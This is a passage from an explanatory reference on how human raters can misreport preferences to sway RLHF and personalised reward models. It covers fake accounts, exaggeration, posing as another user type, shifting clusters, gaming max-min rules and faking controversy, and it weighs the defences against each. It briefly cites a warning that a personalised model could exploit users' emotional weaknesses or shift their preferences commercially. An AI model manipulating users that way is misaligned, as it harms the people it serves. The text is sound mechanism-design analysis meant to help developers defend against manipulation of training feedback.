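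A separate organisation could reduce the loss of privacy by confirming that a rater is a unique person without telling the developer their name. Raters would have to trust that organisation with their documents, and people without documents still could not take part.

Even imperfect identity checks make the other defences work better. Wagman and Conitzer mention a proposal to verify only enough identities to make false names pointless. If checks limited a manipulator to ten accounts instead of 1,000, the influence limiter could give each newcomer 100 times as much initial credit without raising the limit on total damage. With c at 1, the bound on how much honest information the limiter discards would fall by about two-thirds.

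## Personalised and pluralistic reward models

Extra accounts help a manipulator only because everyone shares one policy. If the developer trained a separate policy for each account, someone with ten accounts would influence only their own ten policies. Personalisation therefore removes much of the reason to lie, but separate models need more data than most users will supply. Developers who pool some of the data, or who look for one policy that balances several groups, restore part of the incentive to lie.

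### A model for each user

Suppose the developer fits a reward function to one user's comparisons and uses it to train a policy for that user alone. If the user says the worse response is better, their own policy gets worse and other users' policies stay the same. The 1/k limit on strategyproof rules doesn't apply, because it comes from having to choose one policy for k people.

A user might still exaggerate. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the user values one of them at 1 more than the other, and the drift penalty β is 1. A user who answers honestly gets the response they prefer 73% of the time. If they answer as though the gap were 3, they get it 95% of the time. Exaggerating weakens a penalty that protects the user from errors in the reward model, but the user bears that risk themselves.

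Users who care about the outputs of other people's models have a stronger motive to lie, but lying can't affect those models if each is trained only on its own user's feedback. In practice, personal models would probably start from a common model trained on pooled feedback. Someone with a political aim would then try to influence the common model, and all the earlier problems would apply.

Distrust is another possible motive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model with detailed knowledge of a user's values and emotional weaknesses could craft unusually persuasive content, or gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially useful directions. A user who expects this has a reason to hide their preferences even from their own model. This motive is plausible, but no one has measured it.

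### Posing as another type

Many personalised systems match each user to one of a few known types rather than learning their tastes from scratch. A user who fits none of the types may do better by imitating one.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, analyse a film recommender that recognises three types: people who like only horror, people who like only comedy, and people who like both. Suppose a user enjoys eight of the ten films listed as horror and one of the ten listed as comedy. If they click on everything they enjoy, the system concludes that they like both and recommends all 20 films equally often, so they enjoy 45% of the recommendations. If they never click on the comedy, the system recommends only horror and they enjoy 80%. (This ignores a small share of random recommendations.)

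The platform benefits too, because it gets more clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. But its data are now misleading. The user seems to dislike all comedy, so the platform can't reliably predict what they would click on under a different algorithm. They also prove that adding more user types can reduce the platform's payoff when users are strategic, although it would normally help.

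They suggest offering users several algorithms to choose from, and ways to give feedback. For a language model, this could mean letting people pick a style directly. A user who can select the horror list doesn't need to hide their interest in one comedy.

A fourth type for people who like horror and an occasional comedy would also remove this user's reason to pose, but someone else might then fall between the types. In their paper on the music experiment, Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that strategic users may emphasise how they differ from other preference profiles, and that this particularly affects minorities.

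### The cost of keeping up an act

Imitating another type is less attractive if it means repeatedly choosing things one doesn't want. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system of travel subsidies. A regulator infers each traveller's profile from past choices and offers larger subsidies to people who are harder to persuade to travel sustainably. Someone who likes cycling could pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy, but would then have to drive more often.

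The paper proves that imitation can't pay in any round t for which

t < 1 + (2/D)(C/R)².

C is the smallest amount the imitator loses per round by going against their own taste, and R is how much their expected utility varies between the lowest and highest subsidies. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two profiles' choices, which measures how easily a single choice distinguishes the profiles. For example, if the honest profile chooses the bicycle 60% of the time and the imitated one 50%, whatever the subsidy, D is about 0.02. If C is also half of R, imitation can't leave the imitator better off in the first 25 rounds.

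After that, the result doesn't establish whether imitation benefits the imitator. It also assumes that the imitator keeps one false profile throughout. A more flexible manipulator might behave honestly when the stakes are high and imitate only when they would lose little by it.

Araldo and colleagues emphasise that a regulator may benefit when profiles are hard to tell apart, because this limits what an imitator can gain. But an imitator also gives up less by imitating a similar profile. If the false profile chose the bicycle 55% of the time, D would fall to about 0.005 and C would halve. With R unchanged, the protected period would still be about 25 rounds.

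In simulations based on travel choices in London, imitation left the imitator worse off when the regulator had to learn the profile from behaviour, but better off when the regulator accepted a declared profile immediately.

Those results are encouraging for a language model that learns from what a person uses, but they are much less informative about paid raters. A rater who marks the worse response as better doesn't have to use that response, so C is close to zero.

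### Clusters that move

A developer can also learn the types from the data. Park and colleagues fit a fixed number of reward functions and assign each user to the one that best explains their comparisons, so people with similar tastes share a reward function. Using more reward functions fits individual tastes better but leaves less data to train each one.

Within a cluster, the developer still fits one reward for several people, so burying and exaggeration can still work. Each user also has more influence, supplying 10% of the data in a cluster of ten compared with 0.1% in a pool of 1,000. A false report can also change how users are clustered, which isn't possible when everyone shares one model.

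*Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* (Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) gives an example of this for public facilities on a line, which works equally well for models that differ in formality. Suppose eight users have ideal formality settings of 0, 0.9, 1, 6, 6.1, 7, 7.1 and 8, and the developer trains two models. It groups the users into the two clusters that minimise the total distance between users and their nearest model, and places each model at the median of its cluster. If everyone is honest, the models are at 0.9 and 7, with a total distance of 4.

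The user at 6 now claims to want 36. This report is so extreme that total distance to the reported positions is smallest when it gets its own model and everyone else shares one cluster, whose median is 6.1. The lying user's distance from the nearest model falls from 1 to 0.1, but the total distance for all eight users rises to 20.3, and the three users who wanted an informal model no longer have one.

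The developer could block this particular lie by limiting how extreme a report can be. With a maximum of 20, the original clusters would remain and the liar would be slightly worse off than before.

Some rules guarantee honesty, but the options are severely limited with more than one model. With one model on a line, placing it at the median report is strategyproof and minimises total distance. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, prove that with two models and at least five users, only one deterministic strategyproof rule treats users alike and keeps the total distance within a bounded multiple of the minimum. It places the models at the lowest and highest reports. In the eight-user example this gives a total distance of 7.7 instead of 4, and in the worst case the total is n − 2 times the minimum for n users. With three or more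 models, no such rule exists.

These proofs rely on awkward arrangements of users. Fotakis and Patsilinakos show that honesty is optimal under the ordinary median method if no true cluster consists of a single person and the clusters are far enough apart to stay the same when any of the gaps between neighbouring users shrink by a factor of up to 2 + √3, or about 3.7. The developer must also refuse to provide any models if the reported clusters are too close together or one of them has a single member.

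That would stop the user who claimed to want 36, but an honest person with very unusual tastes would trigger the same refusal. Alternatively, the paper places each model at the ideal setting of a random member of the cluster. If the true clusters are even more clearly separated, this method is strategyproof even with one-person clusters, and the expected total distance is at most twice the minimum.

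Users may well fall into separate groups for some preferences, such as the language they write in. For formality or political tone, they probably form a continuum, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Shared features with personal weights

A third way to save data is to learn a small set of features from everyone's data and a personal set of weights for each user. Park and colleagues model a user's reward for a response as a sum of the shared features, weighted by that user's weights, and fit the features and weights together by maximum likelihood. With 1,000 users and 4,096 original features, separate linear models would have about 4.1 million weights. If ten shared features are enough, and each is a weighted sum of the original ones, the total is about 51,000.

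Their guarantee limits how far each user's policy can fall short of the best one for that user. One part of the limit covers errors in the shared features and shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The other covers errors in the personal weights and shrinks only as that user supplies more comparisons. Both parts shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving either one takes four times as many. For the clustered method, the part that depends on comparisons per user shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

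These results assume that the shared features can express everyone's true reward, that users' tastes are spread across all the features, and that the labels are honest. Park and colleagues don't prove that either personalised method gives users a reason to label honestly.

A user can gain by lying if there are too few shared features. In an example constructed for this reference, five users compare responses that differ in either detail or warmth, and the system can keep only one shared feature. Four users care only about detail, and the fifth cares only about warmth. When answering honestly, each user chooses the response they prefer 73% of the time if the responses differ in the quality they care about, and chooses at random if they differ only in the other quality.

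Keeping detail improves the average log-likelihood of each of the four detail-lovers' relevant comparisons by 0.11, for a total of 0.44. Keeping warmth improves the fifth user's by 0.11, so the system keeps detail. The fifth user then starts choosing the warmer response every time. This raises the improvement from keeping warmth to as much as 0.69, and the system switches to warmth. The fifth user's model now accounts for warmth, but the other four users' models no longer distinguish detailed responses from vague ones.

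The fifth user would have had no need to lie if there had been two shared features. Users of the film recommender similarly gain by lying when the available models don't fit them. A developer can reduce this incentive by adding features, but then needs more data from every user.

Park and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active raters. With an eight-billion-parameter model, personalised and clustered reward models predicted raters' choices significantly better than a pooled one. Personalisation worked less well when the researchers froze the language model and trained only a final layer. The labels came from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how raters would behave if they knew how the system used their answers.

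### Helping the worst-off group

Some developers may want one policy for everyone, but not one that sacrifices a minority. MaxMin-RLHF, a method published in 2024, chooses the policy that gives the worst-off rater or group the highest utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it isn't strategyproof, using the two responses from their earlier example, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0). Rater 1's true feature weights are (1, 0) and rater 2's are (1/2, 1/2), but rater 1 reports (1, −1).

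| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1's reported utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lowest utility that the developer sees | 0 | 3/8 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses a. After the false report, rater 1 seems to get nothing from a, so the developer chooses b to help them. Rater 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Total utility rises slightly, but the rule was meant to protect the worst-off rater, who now gets less than either rater did before.

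The example assumes that the developer learns the reported weights perfectly, ignores the drift penalty and always gives the same response. If the policy could mix responses, this lie would work less well, because the developer would give a with probability 3/7 and b with probability 4/7, and rater 1 would get 9/14, or about 0.64. But rater 1 could recover the full gain by reporting (1/2, −1/2). They would then seem to get 0 from a and only 3/8 from b, so the developer would always give b.

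Rules that favour the worst-off therefore reward raters for pretending to be worst off. This also applies to less extreme rules. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that combine k raters' scores r_i for a response into

(1/α) × log of the average of e^(αr_i).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. A small change in one rater's score r_i affects the result in proportion to e^(αr_i). For example, if α = −1 and two raters report 0 and 2, the rater who reports 0 has 88% of the influence. Under the ordinary average, each would have half.

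Max-min rules also depend on how well off each rater is, but comparisons reveal only the differences between a rater's scores, not their level. In the example, the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features fixes the level. With a more flexible reward model, the developer would have to choose a zero point, such as each rater's score for the reference policy. Raters who understood that choice could work out how to look disadvantaged.

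When the rule compares groups instead of individuals, one person in a group of 1,000 has little influence alone. However, a group of ten gets the same protection as a group of ten thousand, so a coalition could gain a lot of influence by forming its own small group. This follows from how the rule works, though nobody seems to have tested it. Fixing the groups in advance and checking membership would make this tactic harder.

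### Charging raters for their influence

Park and colleagues prove their honesty guarantee for a single shared model, and it relies on payments. Raters report probabilities, and the developer chooses the combined probability with the smallest total distance from the reports. Each rater then pays a charge equal to the extra distance their report imposes on everyone else. The charge works like the prices in the earlier example of a two-item auction.

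Suppose three raters believe that the first response is better with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Using squared distance, the combined probability is the average. For rater 1, the outcomes are:

| Rater 1's report | Combined probability | Squared distance from 0.6 | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

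Rater 1 would report 1 without the charge, but with it, reporting honestly minimises rater 1's total cost, whatever the others report. This is because the total cost now includes the other raters' distances, so rater 1 wants to minimise the same total as the developer. When all raters report honestly, this total is also as small as possible for their true opinions.

The proof assumes that raters would trade money against distance at a known, fixed rate, but a rater with a strong political motive might be willing to pay the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could build them into raters' pay. Paying each rater a flat fee minus the charge would preserve the incentive to report truthfully, as long as the fee didn't depend on the rater's report. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical,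 and the related auction is vulnerable to people who bid under several names.

### Making disagreement visible

Before deciding whether to personalise, a developer needs to know how much raters disagree. A standard reward model hides this because it gives each response one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and sets the probability that A beats B to

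Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If they are both 2, it wins 64% of the time. A second version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts a probability for each.

The researchers summarise the disagreement with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from what they call hidden context, which includes differences in raters and instructions and people's inconsistency. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The mean-and-deviation version detected the conflict between these two aims even when the combined data did not mark which comparisons were which. Its r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the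 harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

It can't determine whether a disagreement is sincere, but a wide range could show the developer where to look. Checking who gave the labels might then reveal a pattern.

Estimating a range doesn't in itself make honesty more rewarding, and Siththaranjan and colleagues offer no guarantee that it does. The effect depends on how the developer uses the range. The researchers suggest ranking responses by a low point in it, such as the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The step-based version with this cautious ranking did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

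This kind of caution gives more weight to objections, so it probably strengthens the incentive to fake them. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and B has a mean of 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their 1% scores are about 0.77 and 0.47, so A ranks first. If some raters give contradictory answers about A that raise its standard deviation to 0.3 without changing its mean, its 1% score drops to 0.30 and B ranks first. These raters can therefore block a response by making it look controversial, without persuading the developer that it is worse on average.

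A developer might reasonably accept that risk for safety questions, but for ordinary disagreements the information could instead help the developer remove a reason for raters to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. Under a single pooled model, the students who need this information have a reason to exaggerate their preference for it. If the developer notices the disagreement and lets the assistant take a student's income into account, those students can get the information by answering honestly.
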